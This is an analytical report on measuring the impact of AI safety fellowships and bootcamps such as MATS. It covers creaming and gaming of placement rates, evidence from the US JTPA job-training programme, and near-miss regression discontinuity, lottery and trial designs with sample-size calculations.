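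## Do placement rates favour candidates who are easy to place?

A fellowship can raise its placement rate by admitting people who were about to get safety jobs anyway. Economists use the term cream skimming, or creaming, for admitting the applicants most likely to score well on an outcome measure, whether or not they gain most from the programme. Critics say placement rates push field-builders to do this. But the applicants who are easiest to place may also do the most valuable work, in which case it could be right to choose them even if they need the least help.

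### Two applicants for one place

Suppose a fellowship has one place left and two applicants. Applicant A will probably enter AI safety even if rejected, and applicant B probably won't. The numbers in the table are invented, and one unit of value is the whole career of someone like B.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the field without the fellowship | 90% | 10% |
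| Chance with it | 95% | 40% |
| Value added if their work is equally valuable | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Value added if A's work is worth ten times B's | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The same, if the fellowship also makes their work 10% better | 1.45 | 0.34 |

An organiser who wanted a high placement rate would choose A, but one who wanted to add people to the field would choose B, because the programme raises B's chance of joining it by six times as much. A would still be the better choice if A's work were worth more than six times B's.

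The answer also depends heavily on what A would have done otherwise. Suppose A's chance without the fellowship were 93% instead of 90%, a difference no admissions panel can detect. Admitting A would then add only 0.2 units, even with A's work worth ten times as much, and B would be the better choice again.

The last row favours A because A will almost certainly do the work, so any improvement in the quality of that work is nearly sure to count.

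People who know these programmes also disagree about which participants account for most of a programme's impact. The ML4Good organiser thinks the best three people at a bootcamp often achieve more than the other 12, and says that ML4Good runs it mostly for those three. The evaluator who audited 17 programmes argues that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the admission threshold. Either could be right, depending on three things that a placement rate doesn't measure: how much more valuable the top three are, how likely they were to enter the field anyway, and how much a bootcamp improves their work.

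### When the US government rewarded placements

The best evidence on creaming comes from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which governed the main federal training programme for disadvantaged Americans from the early 1980s until 2000. About 620 local centres offered classes, subsidised training at private firms and helped people look for work.

The law called for the programme to increase trainees' earnings and employment. According to Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, the government did not reward centres for these increases directly because estimating what trainees would otherwise have earned is slow, expensive and often controversial, and managers need quick feedback. The government instead set targets for the share of trainees who had jobs and for their wages, measured at first when they left the programme and later 13 weeks afterwards.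 *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) puts the largest rewards at 20–30% of a centre's regular budget, and centres could spend this money more freely than their regular budget.

In the late 1980s, researchers ran an experiment at 16 centres that had volunteered. They randomly assigned people the centres had accepted either to a group that could use the programme or to one that could not for 18 months. The difference in later earnings between the two groups showed what access to the programme had added.

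Heckman and colleagues used this experiment to test whether the rewarded outcomes predicted the real gains. They sorted participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre, and estimated each group's gains in earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. Then they checked whether the groups with better short-term results had gained more.

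The short-term measures mostly failed to predict earnings gains. Of the 32 relationships that Heckman and colleagues estimated between the measures and gains, 20 were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. No measure explained more than about an eighth of the variation in gains. Groups of women who earned a dollar an hour more on leaving the programme gained about $580 less over 18 months. The measures predicted gains somewhat better for men. Groups of men with more members in work after 13 weeks tended to have larger earnings gains over 30 months, although this result fell just short of statistical significance at the usual level.

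One possible reason is that good training can lead people to train further. They then earn less for a while and more later, so a short-term measure of earnings would make the programme look worse for the people it had helped most. A fellowship could have the same problem if it persuades someone to start a doctorate instead of taking a job.

#### Did the people who were easiest to place gain less?

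Some groups with good job prospects gained less than others, and some gained more.

| Group when they applied | Job prospects | Estimated gain in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Women receiving welfare | Worse | $3,624 over 30 months |
| Women not receiving welfare | Better | –$947 over 30 months |
| Men with a job | Better | $2,839 over 18 months |
| Men neither working nor looking for work | Worse | –$2,194 over 18 months |

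By these estimates, creaming would have favoured the women who gained less and the men who gained more. But the table shows two of the clearest contrasts. Heckman and colleagues ran 32 tests for such differences, and only five were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two.

They also tried another method, which assumes that the programme did not change how people ranked by earnings. They could then compare, for example, the middle earner in the group with access to the programme with the middle earner in the group without it. A later account, *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011), reports that the lowest-earning fifth of women gained nothing, because they earned nothing with or without access to the programme. Between the 20th and 90th percentiles the gain was fairly steady, at around $800 over 18 months,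 and it was larger above that.

If that is right, most people who would have done well anyway gained about as much as people with worse prospects, unlike A and B in the example above. Heckman and colleagues concluded that creaming had little effect on the programme's overall impact, and was objectionable mainly because it was unfair to the people who missed out.

Estimates of gains for small groups are imprecise, so a weak relationship would be likely even if placements did carry some information about gains. The study also could not show whether the rewards made staff work harder and so raised everyone's gains.

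Heckman and colleagues found six other studies of the same question, covering several training and welfare-to-work programmes. Four reached similar conclusions and two were more mixed. The study most favourable to short-term measures looked at a scheme that trained people on welfare as home health aides. The scheme gave much the same training to fairly similar people, which makes it more like a research fellowship than JTPA was. Chetty and colleagues recently found that the job-training programmes with the most placements in their target sector also raised earnings most, which also favours short-term measures. Placement may therefore be a better guide for fellowships than it was for JTPA, but someone would have to check.

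#### Did staff really choose the easiest people?

A study of Tennessee in 1987 estimated that 70.7% of JTPA trainees found jobs, and that 61.6% would have if trainees had been chosen at random from those eligible. The gap may partly reflect creaming, where staff select the people who are easiest to place, but Barnow and Smith point out that much of it could come from who applied. Many eligible people had steady low-paid jobs or were not looking for work, so they had little reason to sign up.

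Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, avoided some of this problem by looking only at applicants. They had data on everyone who applied to one centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, over two years. For each applicant, they predicted earnings in the 18 months after random assignment and the lifetime gain from taking part, then tested which of these made acceptance more likely.

Caseworkers there preferred the applicants with the worst prospects, despite the rewards for doing the opposite. The researchers attributed this to a social-work outlook among the staff and suggested that the rewards might even have been a useful counterweight. But there was only weak evidence that caseworkers chose the people who would gain most, so they were not simply choosing B over A.

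This was one centre out of more than 600. Only about a third of its applicants reached random assignment, and some of the others may have dropped out voluntarily. Still, it shows that a financial reward does not necessarily lead to creaming if the people who choose applicants care more about something else.

The incentive to choose people who are easy to place probably became stronger under JTPA's successor, the Workforce Investment Act. Most states had adjusted JTPA targets for the local economy and the kind of people each centre served, so centres whose clients were harder to place had easier targets. The new programme had no automatic adjustment. Barnow and Smith cite an internal government study, based on a brief survey of states in the Chicago region, which found that local areas were registering only half as many people as under JTPA, although start-up problems may explain part of the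 drop. Some areas were choosing people by their likelihood of success instead of their need.

Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied welfare-to-work-style contracts as they moved from partly to wholly performance-based payment. Providers did favour people who were easier to place, but this had little effect on the programmes' results. Full performance pay seemed to get more of the readily employable people into jobs, but did not make those jobs last longer. A placement rate taken soon after the programme would have shown the rise in placements, but not that the jobs lasted no longer.

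#### Choosing when to count

JTPA centres could also improve their results without changing whom they admitted. A trainee's outcome counted only when the centre formally ended their enrolment, and managers had some choice about when to do that.

Courty and Marschke studied these dates at the centres in the experiment. Centres tended to end trainees' enrolment immediately if they had a job when their training finished, and otherwise to wait until the 90-day limit in case they found one. The performance year ended on 30 June. A centre well above its target in June could end the enrolment of its jobless trainees then, without reducing its reward, and start the next year with fewer likely failures.

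When the government switched to checking employment about three months after people left, Courty and Marschke interviewed managers at 11 of the centres. Most said their staff had begun tracking former trainees until the check. Some centres offered help with child care, transport or clothing during those months. After the third month, they stopped contacting people.

Some of this may have helped trainees, but *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that manipulating the dates made the programme less effective. Barnow and Smith describe the estimated loss as surprisingly large. The estimate relied partly on comparing centres that seemed to manipulate dates more with centres that seemed to do so less. The experiment had not randomised how much centres manipulated dates, so other differences between them could account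 for some of the estimated loss.

Courty describes a cycle in which the government set a measure, managers learned to game it, and the government found out and changed the measure, which could lead to new gaming. For example, some centres had enrolled people only after they found a job, so failures never appeared in the figures. In 1992 the government began to require earlier enrolment.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose a way to detect a Goodhart effect when the behaviour is hidden. A researcher compares how closely a measure tracks the real goal before and after rewards start to depend on it. If the link weakens, people are probably gaming the measure. Their data from a public organisation fitted this pattern. Nobody could yet run the test on AI safety fellowships, because it requires a good measure of the real goal and a known start date for the rewards.

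### How far does the comparison carry over?

AI safety programmes are at least as free to choose what they count as JTPA centres were. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began, so any of them could wait to survey alumni until more had found jobs. There is no evidence that they do this to improve their figures, and waiting can be sensible when careers take time to develop.

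Fellowships also publish placement rates without adjusting for whom they admit. If a donor compares LASR Labs' 90% with BlueDot's 25%, the comparison favours the more selective programme. JTPA's designers tried to avoid this kind of comparison.

AI safety programmes are rewarded for placements much less directly than JTPA centres were, though. The centres knew that their budgets depended on a formula, but there is no public evidence that any AI safety funder pays for placements in that way. A fellowship with a low placement rate might lose a grant, but it might also persuade the funder that its applicants were harder to place.

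The two kinds of programme also have different aims. The law required JTPA centres to serve people who could benefit and were most in need, so the caseworkers in Corpus Christi were following part of their instructions. Donors fund fellowships mainly to reduce risks from AI rather than to help the fellows, so a fellowship has no similar reason to prefer an applicant with worse prospects unless that person would add more to the field.

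Creaming could also matter far more in AI safety. When most trainees gain about $800, a centre's choice of whom to admit makes little difference to total earnings. If one researcher's work is worth ten times another's, the choice makes a large difference, and favouring candidates who are easy to place could help or hurt. The small effects in job training are therefore weak evidence about whether fellowships admit the wrong people.

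### Why does MATS choose the strongest applicants?

Kidd says MATS deliberately selects the strongest applicants it can find, then gives them a mentor, computing resources, staff support and a group of peers so that they can do as well as possible. This fits its aim of getting people into the field sooner.

Its volunteer mentors make the final decision, though. Staff help them choose but cannot make them accept someone they don't want.

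A mentor who has ten weeks to finish a project will usually want someone who can already do research, whether or not MATS publishes a placement rate. Kidd considers the most important results to be new research organisations, leading roles in safety teams and research that shapes the field, and he says these typically appear 6–18 months after the programme. A programme that cared mostly about its placement rate would have little reason to look for founders, since each founder counts as only one placement.

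The placement rate might still influence admissions indirectly. Each round, MATS includes some mentors for variety, and uses their fellows' outcomes and feedback when choosing mentors for later rounds. If those outcomes include whether fellows got jobs, mentors who want to be invited back have a reason to choose people who are easy to place. Kidd has not said which outcomes MATS uses or how much they matter.

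The remedy depends on whether the measure or the mentors are responsible. If organisers choose A to raise their placement rate, a donor could change how they select by asking for a better measure. If mentors choose A because they want a capable assistant, a new measure would change little, and the donor would have to pay for extra mentoring time for people like B or find mentors who prefer to teach beginners.

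Selecting the applicants who would benefit most would be difficult in any case. Heckman and colleagues cite two studies that found caseworkers could not predict who would gain most from training. Mentors may be good at judging research ability, but they would also have to guess what each applicant would do without the fellowship. They learn much less about how rejected applicants turn out than about those they accept, so they have little chance to improve those guesses.

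#### Do fellowships mostly admit each other's alumni?

A fellowship that wanted people who were easy to place could choose applicants whom another fellowship had already selected and trained. In Clay's LinkedIn data, only 12.4% of alumni had done another fellowship first (15.1% at MATS and 9.5% at ERA). Clay took this as a sign that fellowships mostly bring in people from outside the usual sequence of programmes.

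This counts against the more extreme version of the charge. But someone can be new to fellowships and still be easy to place, for example if they have a doctorate in machine learning. The 12.4% also means little without the corresponding figure for applicants. If 4% of applicants had done a fellowship before, they were more than three times as likely as the others to get a place, but if 12% had, they were almost equally likely. Programmes could work this out from their application forms.

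Better evidence of creaming would be an admissions decision that makes sense only if the placement rate matters. Suppose a bootcamp repeatedly chose people who already had job offers over stronger students with two years of a degree left. The people with offers would raise its placement rate immediately, while the students would lower it for two years. ARENA's summer cohort included six people who already had offers, but it would be odd for ARENA to publish this if it had admitted them to improve its figures.

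#### Generalists and people changing career late

Programmes offer few routes for generalists and experienced professionals, even though employers struggle to fill many of the jobs these people could do. Placement rates might be part of the reason. An experienced manager may take most of a year to find a suitable post, and so would not count as a success in BlueDot's figure, which covers only the first six months.

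A programme that turned such people away to protect its placement rate could be making an expensive mistake. Employers in the 2024 survey valued filling a senior post at $1.45 million and a junior post at $272,000. At those values, raising one person's chance of filling an otherwise empty senior post by two percentage points is worth $29,000, and raising another person's chance of filling an otherwise empty junior post by ten points is worth $27,200. The junior candidate's improvement would raise the placement rate five times as much.

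It isn't clear that placement rates discourage programmes from admitting experienced people. If a job is hard to fill because few people can do it, those few should be easy to place, and a programme that wanted more placements would look for them. Placement rates are more of a problem when employers are slow to trust newcomers, because a capable newcomer may then apply for months without success.

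Other explanations have nothing to do with measurement. Research fellowships depend on researchers as mentors, and researchers mostly want to supervise research. One reader of the audit thought many people choose technical research by default, although their existing skills would suit them for more senior work in operations or governance. If so, programmes could do some good by persuading people to apply for different jobs, but a placement rate would not measure that benefit.

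### The pull towards recognisable employers

Counting placements can also affect which jobs people want. Evaluators can easily classify someone who works for a well-known AI safety organisation, but they are more likely to miss someone who does equally useful work on AI in a government department or at an insurance company, particularly if they rely on job titles.

80,000 Hours faced a similar complaint about its points system. Around 2019, people in the effective altruism movement were debating why so many of them wanted to work for the movement's own organisations, which had far more good applicants than jobs. One critic blamed the scoring. Based on 80,000 Hours' 2015 description of the system, he thought it would give 10 points to a student who merely planned to work at such an organisation, 1 point to someone who switched from industry to an economics doctorate, and nothing to someone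 who stayed in neuroscience. He argued that local groups that took the system literally would try to persuade everyone to aim for the same few employers.

80,000 Hours replied that the description was out of date and that staff judged the larger career changes case by case. Nearly everyone rated 100 or more was already doing valuable work, so a plan alone would not normally earn that rating. Only 25% of its top-rated changes involved jobs at effective altruist organisations, and such jobs were one of its ten priority career paths. It thought judging cases individually made the score harder to game but harder to explain to outsiders.

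The reply convincingly answers the claim that 80,000 Hours itself rewarded empty plans, but is less convincing about the pull towards these employers. Another participant thought 25% was high, given how few of the world's jobs were at these organisations. 80,000 Hours said that the figure came from a small number of cases and partly reflected its contacts, which were strongest within the movement. The staff member who replied agreed that the best share for the movement as a whole would be lower.

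The critic then said he was less worried about how 80,000 Hours used the score than about other groups copying it. 80,000 Hours could correct a crude category by looking at each person's circumstances, but a student group organiser might have only the published examples as a guide.

The person who had started the debate offered a different explanation. Wanting to work for an effective altruist organisation was a quick way to show commitment. The leader of a local group could safely report a success if a student turned down a hedge fund for one of these jobs, but might be less sure if the student started an economics doctorate. Applying to familiar organisations also took less research than finding the best employer in an unfamiliar field. Both could happen without any points, and the writer did not know how common the problem was.

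In its December 2019 review, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had not said clearly enough that people could find high-impact jobs outside the movement's organisations. It had noticed the problem the year before and published an article about it, but decided that this was not enough. It recorded podcast episodes on the subject and added more vacancies to its job board, almost all of them outside those organisations.

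80,000 Hours admitted to poor communication, not to a fault in the score, so we can't tell from this whether the points had steered anyone. Another of its mistakes suggests that readers can get the wrong idea without seeing a score. In early 2020, a staff member informally asked several highly engaged members of the movement how much 80,000 Hours valued careers in AI compared with its other priorities for the long-term future. Their answers were two to five times as high as the staff's. They had presumably got this impression from what 80,000 Hours published and promoted.

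The person who started the 2019 debate thought that technical AI safety had largely avoided the problem, because a machine-learning doctorate or a job at DeepMind already carried plenty of status. The same status could now draw people towards big AI companies even when they would be more useful elsewhere. A programme could reduce its contribution to this by asking alumni to describe their work, then having someone classify the descriptions without seeing the employers' names.

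## What would measure a programme's effect better?

To measure its effect, a programme needs to know how similar people fared without it. Selective programmes already have records of such people, because they reject far more applicants than they accept. None of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published what happened to the applicants it rejected. The audit's evaluator proposed a cheap way to find out what happened to them.

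### Comparing people on either side of the threshold

A near-miss applicant is someone rejected with a score just below the admission threshold. The proposed study has four steps:

1. Take the scores that reviewers gave to past applicants.
2. Pick out the people who scored close to the threshold, both accepted and rejected.
3. Use LinkedIn and other public sources to find out who was working full time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision.
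4. Estimate how much that share jumps at the threshold.

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. People with higher scores tend to do better anyway, so the analyst fits one line to the outcomes of accepted applicants and another to those of rejected applicants, then measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. Let *Y* be 1 for someone who is in AI safety at eighteen months and 0 for someone who isn't, *S* the person's score and *c* the threshold. Then

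jump = (average *Y* as *S* approaches *c* from above) − (average *Y* as *S* approaches *c* from below)

The jump is the difference acceptance makes to someone at the threshold. Suppose 80% of all accepted applicants end up in the field and 25% of all rejected ones do. Most of that 55-point gap could be a selection effect. If the two lines reach the threshold at 62% and 45%, the jump is only 17 points.

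Some accepted people decline their places, and some rejected people get in by another route. The analyst can allow for both:

effect of taking part = jump in *Y* ÷ jump in the share who take part

If 90% of people just above the threshold take part and 5% of those just below do, the 17-point jump implies an effect of 17 ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 20 points.

The same method could test whether MATS speeds people up, which Kidd says is its main aim. The evaluator suggested that the date of someone's first safety job is usually public too, so a study could estimate how many months sooner accepted applicants start working in safety.

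Programmes can't simply hand over their records, though, because applicants gave their data for an admissions decision, not for a study of their careers. The evaluator thinks a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that its legitimate interests justify the new use. It should also replace names with codes and report no individual results. Future application forms could include a tick box for consent, but asking past applicants could bring back the non-response problem.

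### How similar are near-misses?

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Chan, 2023) reports one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people who were already motivated by AI safety when the researcher met them. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since. On a ten-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.05, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is nearly half the width of the 5-to-8 range where most ratings fell.

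If such changes are independent and normally distributed, and two people start half a point apart, the lower-rated one will finish ahead about 40% of the time. If they start two points apart, that falls to about 15%. Scores like these can separate strong applicants from weak ones but are not much use for choosing between applicants near the admission cutoff.

The ratings came from one person, who reconstructed the earlier ones from memory and did not take the results too seriously. Each rating also followed a single meeting, whereas an application may include a coding test and work samples. But many reviewers have little time for each application. Chan reports that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI were expected to spend about ten minutes on each. Beth Barnes, who later ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, thinks she probably scored below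 the usual pass mark on the coding test for a bootcamp she attended.

Student groups have also compared application scores with later engagement. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside found no correlation between scores for a selective fellowship run by Yale's effective altruism group and how involved people later became. A similar group at the London School of Economics also found no correlation between total scores and engagement, but some of the component scores did predict it.

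A reader of the Yale study objected that it covered only people who were admitted. At a graduate school, for example, test scores often fail to predict success among admitted students, even when they would predict it across all applicants. This objection is a good reason not to abandon selection because of the Yale result, but it matters less for a near-miss study, which compares only people within a narrow range of scores and can adjust for any trend within that range.

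But the scores must mean roughly the same thing for everyone. A manager experienced in technical hiring warned that panel members can use the same label for different criteria without noticing, and that definitions drift when the panel changes. A programme could check this by comparing two reviewers' scores for the same application.

### What happened to Dutch scientists near the threshold?

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this kind of design to study grants for recent PhD graduates in the Netherlands. The funder ranked applicants by score and funded only the highest scorers. The study compared applicants one or two ranks above the cutoff with those one or two ranks below it.

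| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. Elsewhere in the ranking, people in neighbouring positions had similar chances of winning a mid-career grant. This makes it unlikely that the narrow winners were simply better scientists.

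But there was no jump in publications or citations, so the early grant helped people's careers without making their research measurably more productive or influential. Similarly, if a fellowship's name impressed employers, its alumni could get more jobs without doing better work.

Of the narrow winners, 26% won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. This 16-point gap arose partly because the losers were less likely to apply. Among those who applied, about 44% of the winners and 25% of the losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same success rate as before, about 15% would have won. If the winners had applied only as often as the losers, about 18% would have won. The difference in applications therefore explains between about a third and a half of the gap.

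Comparing a fellowship's participants with near-misses, the applicants it narrowly rejected, can overstate its benefit if rejection discourages people. Chan has spoken to several people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from MATS and another programme. Although MATS helped discourage them, a near-miss study would count their departure as part of its benefit, because the accepted applicants would look better by comparison. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether near-misses stopped applying elsewhere. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which might reduce the harm.

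Studies of medical research grants give similar reasons for caution. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that UK researchers who won early-career grants later raised more research income than those who did not, but their academic output did not otherwise differ overall. Women who won, however, gained citations and influence compared with women who did not.

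*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that young Russian medical scientists who won grants did not increase their output more than rejected applicants did. Combining these results with studies from four other countries showed a small apparent benefit, which the paper attributes to young scientists who already published often and whose output was growing anyway. A fellowship that compared its alumni with all its rejected applicants could likewise mistake growth that would have happened anyway for its own effect. It therefore needs to compare applicants who were just above the selection threshold with those just below it.

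### How many applicants would a study need?

A study needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from luck. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share who would enter the field without the programme and *p*₂ the share who would with it. With the constant set at 7.85, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

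| Share in the field without and with the programme | People per side, simple comparison | People per side, discontinuity design |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55 | 220 |
| 50% and 65% | 170 | 670 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 1,540 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 6,250 |

The last column assumes that scores are spread evenly around the threshold and that outcomes follow a straight line on each side. Under these assumptions, the design needs four times as many people, because it has to separate the jump in outcomes at the threshold from the tendency of higher scorers to do better.

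Most fellowships and bootcamps are far too small for this. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA just under 30. A programme with 15 accepted and 15 rejected applicants close to the threshold in each round would need four rounds to detect a rise from 50% to 75% with a simple comparison, and 26 rounds to detect a rise from 50% to 60%.

A single round would show almost nothing. If nine of the 15 accepted applicants and seven of the 15 near-misses were in the field after eighteen months, the difference would be 13 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 35 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 22-point decrease to a 48-point increase. A programme should publish that range, because if it reported only "no significant effect", readers could easily conclude that the programme doesn't work.

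The evaluator therefore recommends pooling data from several programmes. The programmes' scores are not directly comparable, but researchers could follow Bol and colleagues in using each person's distance in rank from the threshold. The result would be an average across programmes, so it could not show whether MATS works better than LASR Labs. Much of the data could come from a database that Kairos is building to share information about participants and job applicants with their consent.

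#### Where is MATS's threshold?

MATS is larger, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort, but it has no single cutoff for acceptance. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, MATS first reviewed applications centrally for the summer 2026 cohort. Before that, each research stream reviewed its own. The new system gives applicants for empirical research a composite of five scores.

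Applicants who pass the second stage still have to get through later ones, so passing it gives them only a modest chance of a place. Some people also advance by special routes, so the second-stage threshold doesn't cleanly separate those who advance from those who don't. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that about 11% of one such group were later ranked, compared with 19% of people who advanced in the usual way.

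Suppose passing the second stage raises someone's chance of joining MATS by 15 percentage points, and MATS raises a fellow's chance of a safety career by 25 points. Passing the stage would then raise the chance of such a career by less than four points. Even a simple comparison would need about 2,800 people in each group to detect an effect that small.

A better measure would compare the last applicant each mentor accepted with the first one they turned down, which could provide up to 100 pairs per cohort. But if a mentor takes only one fellow, the pair would be their first and second choices, who may differ more than two people in the middle of a long list. Another mentor may also have accepted the second choice.

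### What could a near-miss study get wrong?

The jump measures the effect on people near the threshold, so it may be a poor guide to the effect on the best participants. The ML4Good organiser raised this objection because ML4Good runs its bootcamps mostly for the top three people. A near-miss study would not compare those three with equally good people who failed to get in.

Suppose a bootcamp adds 10 units of useful work through each of its top three participants and one unit through each of the other 12, for a total of 42. A researcher who found an effect of one unit at the threshold and multiplied it by all 15 participants would miss nearly two-thirds of the total.

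The evaluator accepts that the estimate is local but thinks it is often the one a funder needs. It helps a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist. Pooling data from several programmes could also help, because it would cover a wider range of ability than data from one. For example, someone whom a very selective fellowship narrowly rejects might be among the strongest applicants to a bootcamp.

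Rejected applicants may also join a different programme. Suppose 40% of people would enter the field without any fellowship and 65% would with one. If half of the near-misses get a place on an equally good fellowship elsewhere, 52.5% of them will enter the field, and the measured effect will fall from 25 percentage points to 12.5. The sample needed for a simple comparison will rise from about 60 per side to 240.

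The smaller figure correctly measures how much the first fellowship helps its own applicants, given their other options, but it can understate the benefit to the field as a whole. If someone the first fellowship narrowly rejected takes the last place at the second, another applicant loses that place. Adding a place at the first fellowship would therefore free one at the second for another person, whom the study doesn't include.

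Timing is another concern, because Kidd expects human-level AI soon and doubts that a trial would report in time to be useful. The evaluator replied that this is an argument for studying past applicants. Eighteen months have already passed for everyone who applied in 2024, and a study of them would not require mentors to take anyone they had not chosen. This is convincing for programmes that kept consistent scores, but results for MATS's first centrally reviewed cohort will not be available until around the end of 2027.

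### Letting chance decide

A programme could avoid most of the problems with scores by drawing lots among applicants it considers equally good. The winners and losers would differ only by chance. One reader of the audit with experience in global health suggested that MATS do this for one round and follow both groups for three to five years.

Kidd did not think it would be worth the risk of giving mentors slightly weaker fellows. He thought the results might help compare fellowships with other ways of reducing risk, or help MATS's staff decide whether to work on something else, but he did not expect a large benefit.

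MATS could hold a lottery without overriding its mentors. Each mentor would name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and a coin toss would decide which one got the place. If half of the 100 mentors took part, one cohort would provide 50 pairs, nearly enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take eight cohorts, or a little under three years at MATS's present rate.

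Some people would still find a lottery unfair, since the best applicant might miss out through bad luck. One supporter replied that the order of close candidates is mostly noise and that announcing the rules in advance could make the process fairer. The programme could also give the losers a certificate saying they had reached the standard. If the certificate impressed employers, the losers would do better and the measured effect would shrink, but the drop would show how much of the fellowship's value comes from its name.

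Another suggestion was to assign people at random to one of two programmes. Everyone would get a place, and the study would show which programme helped more, but not whether either was better than no programme.

#### Trials of career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, has already run two randomised trials of services like those in AI safety. In one, 134 people applied for an hour of career advice and 68 received an invitation. In the other, 321 people applied for a nine-week online course and 161 received an invitation. In both trials, the remaining applicants received an email apologising instead. The charity publicly registered its plans beforehand and surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

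People invited to an advice call reported more career-related actions than those who were not. For instance, the share who said they had found a new role where they could help animals was about ten percentage points higher. People invited to the course reported more changes to their career plans than those turned away, and the share reporting small changes to their long-term plans was 21 percentage points higher. Neither service had much effect on attitudes.

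These results are weaker than the design suggests. More people in the control groups than in the treatment groups failed to complete the second survey, so the remaining respondents were no longer comparable across groups. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers still regarded the results as tentative evidence that both services helped.

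The trials were also fairly small. With full responses and a simple comparison, the advice trial could reliably have detected a rise from 50% to at least about 73%, and the course trial a rise from 50% to at least about 65%. Only 42 of the 161 people invited to the course finished it. If the course raised the chance of a career change by 20 points for those 42 and did nothing for the others, the average effect would be about five points, which the trial would probably have missed.

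The charity also checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. The results looked promising and did not depend on who answered a survey, but someone had to judge whether each job was an improvement. An economist who advised on the work recommended using a rater who did not know which group each person was in, and offering larger rewards for completing surveys.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) later adopted a measure closer to 80,000 Hours' old points. One unit is roughly the value of one additional top candidate taking an average job at an effective animal charity. From 2022, staff based their estimates on interviews with course participants who had found such jobs, and they estimated that the course had produced five units so far. This is a more modest claim than a count of everyone placed, but it again depends on people's guesses about what they would otherwise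 have done.

#### Studying people who did not attend

The organisers of an effective altruism conference in Melbourne in 2023 compared attendees with people on a mailing list who did not attend. They surveyed both groups around the time of the conference and again about six months later, then calculated

effect = (change among attendees) − (change among non-attendees)

This method, called difference in differences, works even if the groups start at different levels. Attendees already had 12.9 friends in the movement on average, compared with 4.9 for the others. But the method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

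Only 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees answered both surveys. Of 20 measures, including views, volunteering and job applications, only donations showed a significant difference in change between the groups. Non-attendees' donations fell by A$1,263 on average, while attendees' donations rose by A$43. The organisers did not believe the conference had caused this. The second survey missed the end of the Australian tax year in June, when some people make their only donation, and most of the difference disappeared without the three largest donors.

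The study gives some reason to doubt that the conference greatly changed the average attendee, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. One reader calculated that the study had about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size it typically observed, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. The team that supports these conferences thinks much of the conferences' value comes from a few people who find a job or collaborator. Many attendees had probably been to earlier conferences, so their "before" answers may already have included some of the benefit.

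Accidents can provide larger samples. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation of the 2012 American political science annual meeting because of a hurricane. With data on 29,000 articles, they estimated that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points, an effect too small for a study of a few dozen people to detect. If an AI safety programme ever has to cancel a cohort after choosing its participants, it should keep the list so that they can be compared with people who took part in other cohorts.

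### Asking employers and hiding the names

None of these comparisons shows whether an employer would have found someone equally good for the job. The evaluator suggests asking the hiring manager, at the time of the hire, who the other finalists were and what the manager would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. This would take a few minutes, and the manager would still remember the alternatives. 80,000 Hours' checks on its headhunting are the closest existing example the evaluator found.

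A hiring manager's answer would help estimate how replaceable the alumnus was, but not what the alumnus would have done without the programme. Managers may also overstate how much they needed the person they just chose. Records of how long posts stayed open, and how often employers readvertised them, would be a less subjective check.

To find out whether a programme improves research, someone has to assess the work. Kidd has suggested that a panel of experts could judge what fellows produce by the end of MATS, which would give an answer much sooner than waiting to see how their careers develop. MATS already has reviewers score fellows' research plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* examines whether the scores are related to mentors' evaluations and later publications, and treats the grading as essentially noise if they are not.

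A programme could pay both fellows and applicants who were nearly accepted to do the same short research task a year later, then remove their names and mix the work together before experts marked it. The second group is needed because scores for fellows alone would not show what MATS had added. Each piece would need several markers, because experts often disagree. Chan mentions a paper on adversarial training that received initial review scores of 3, 5 and 9.

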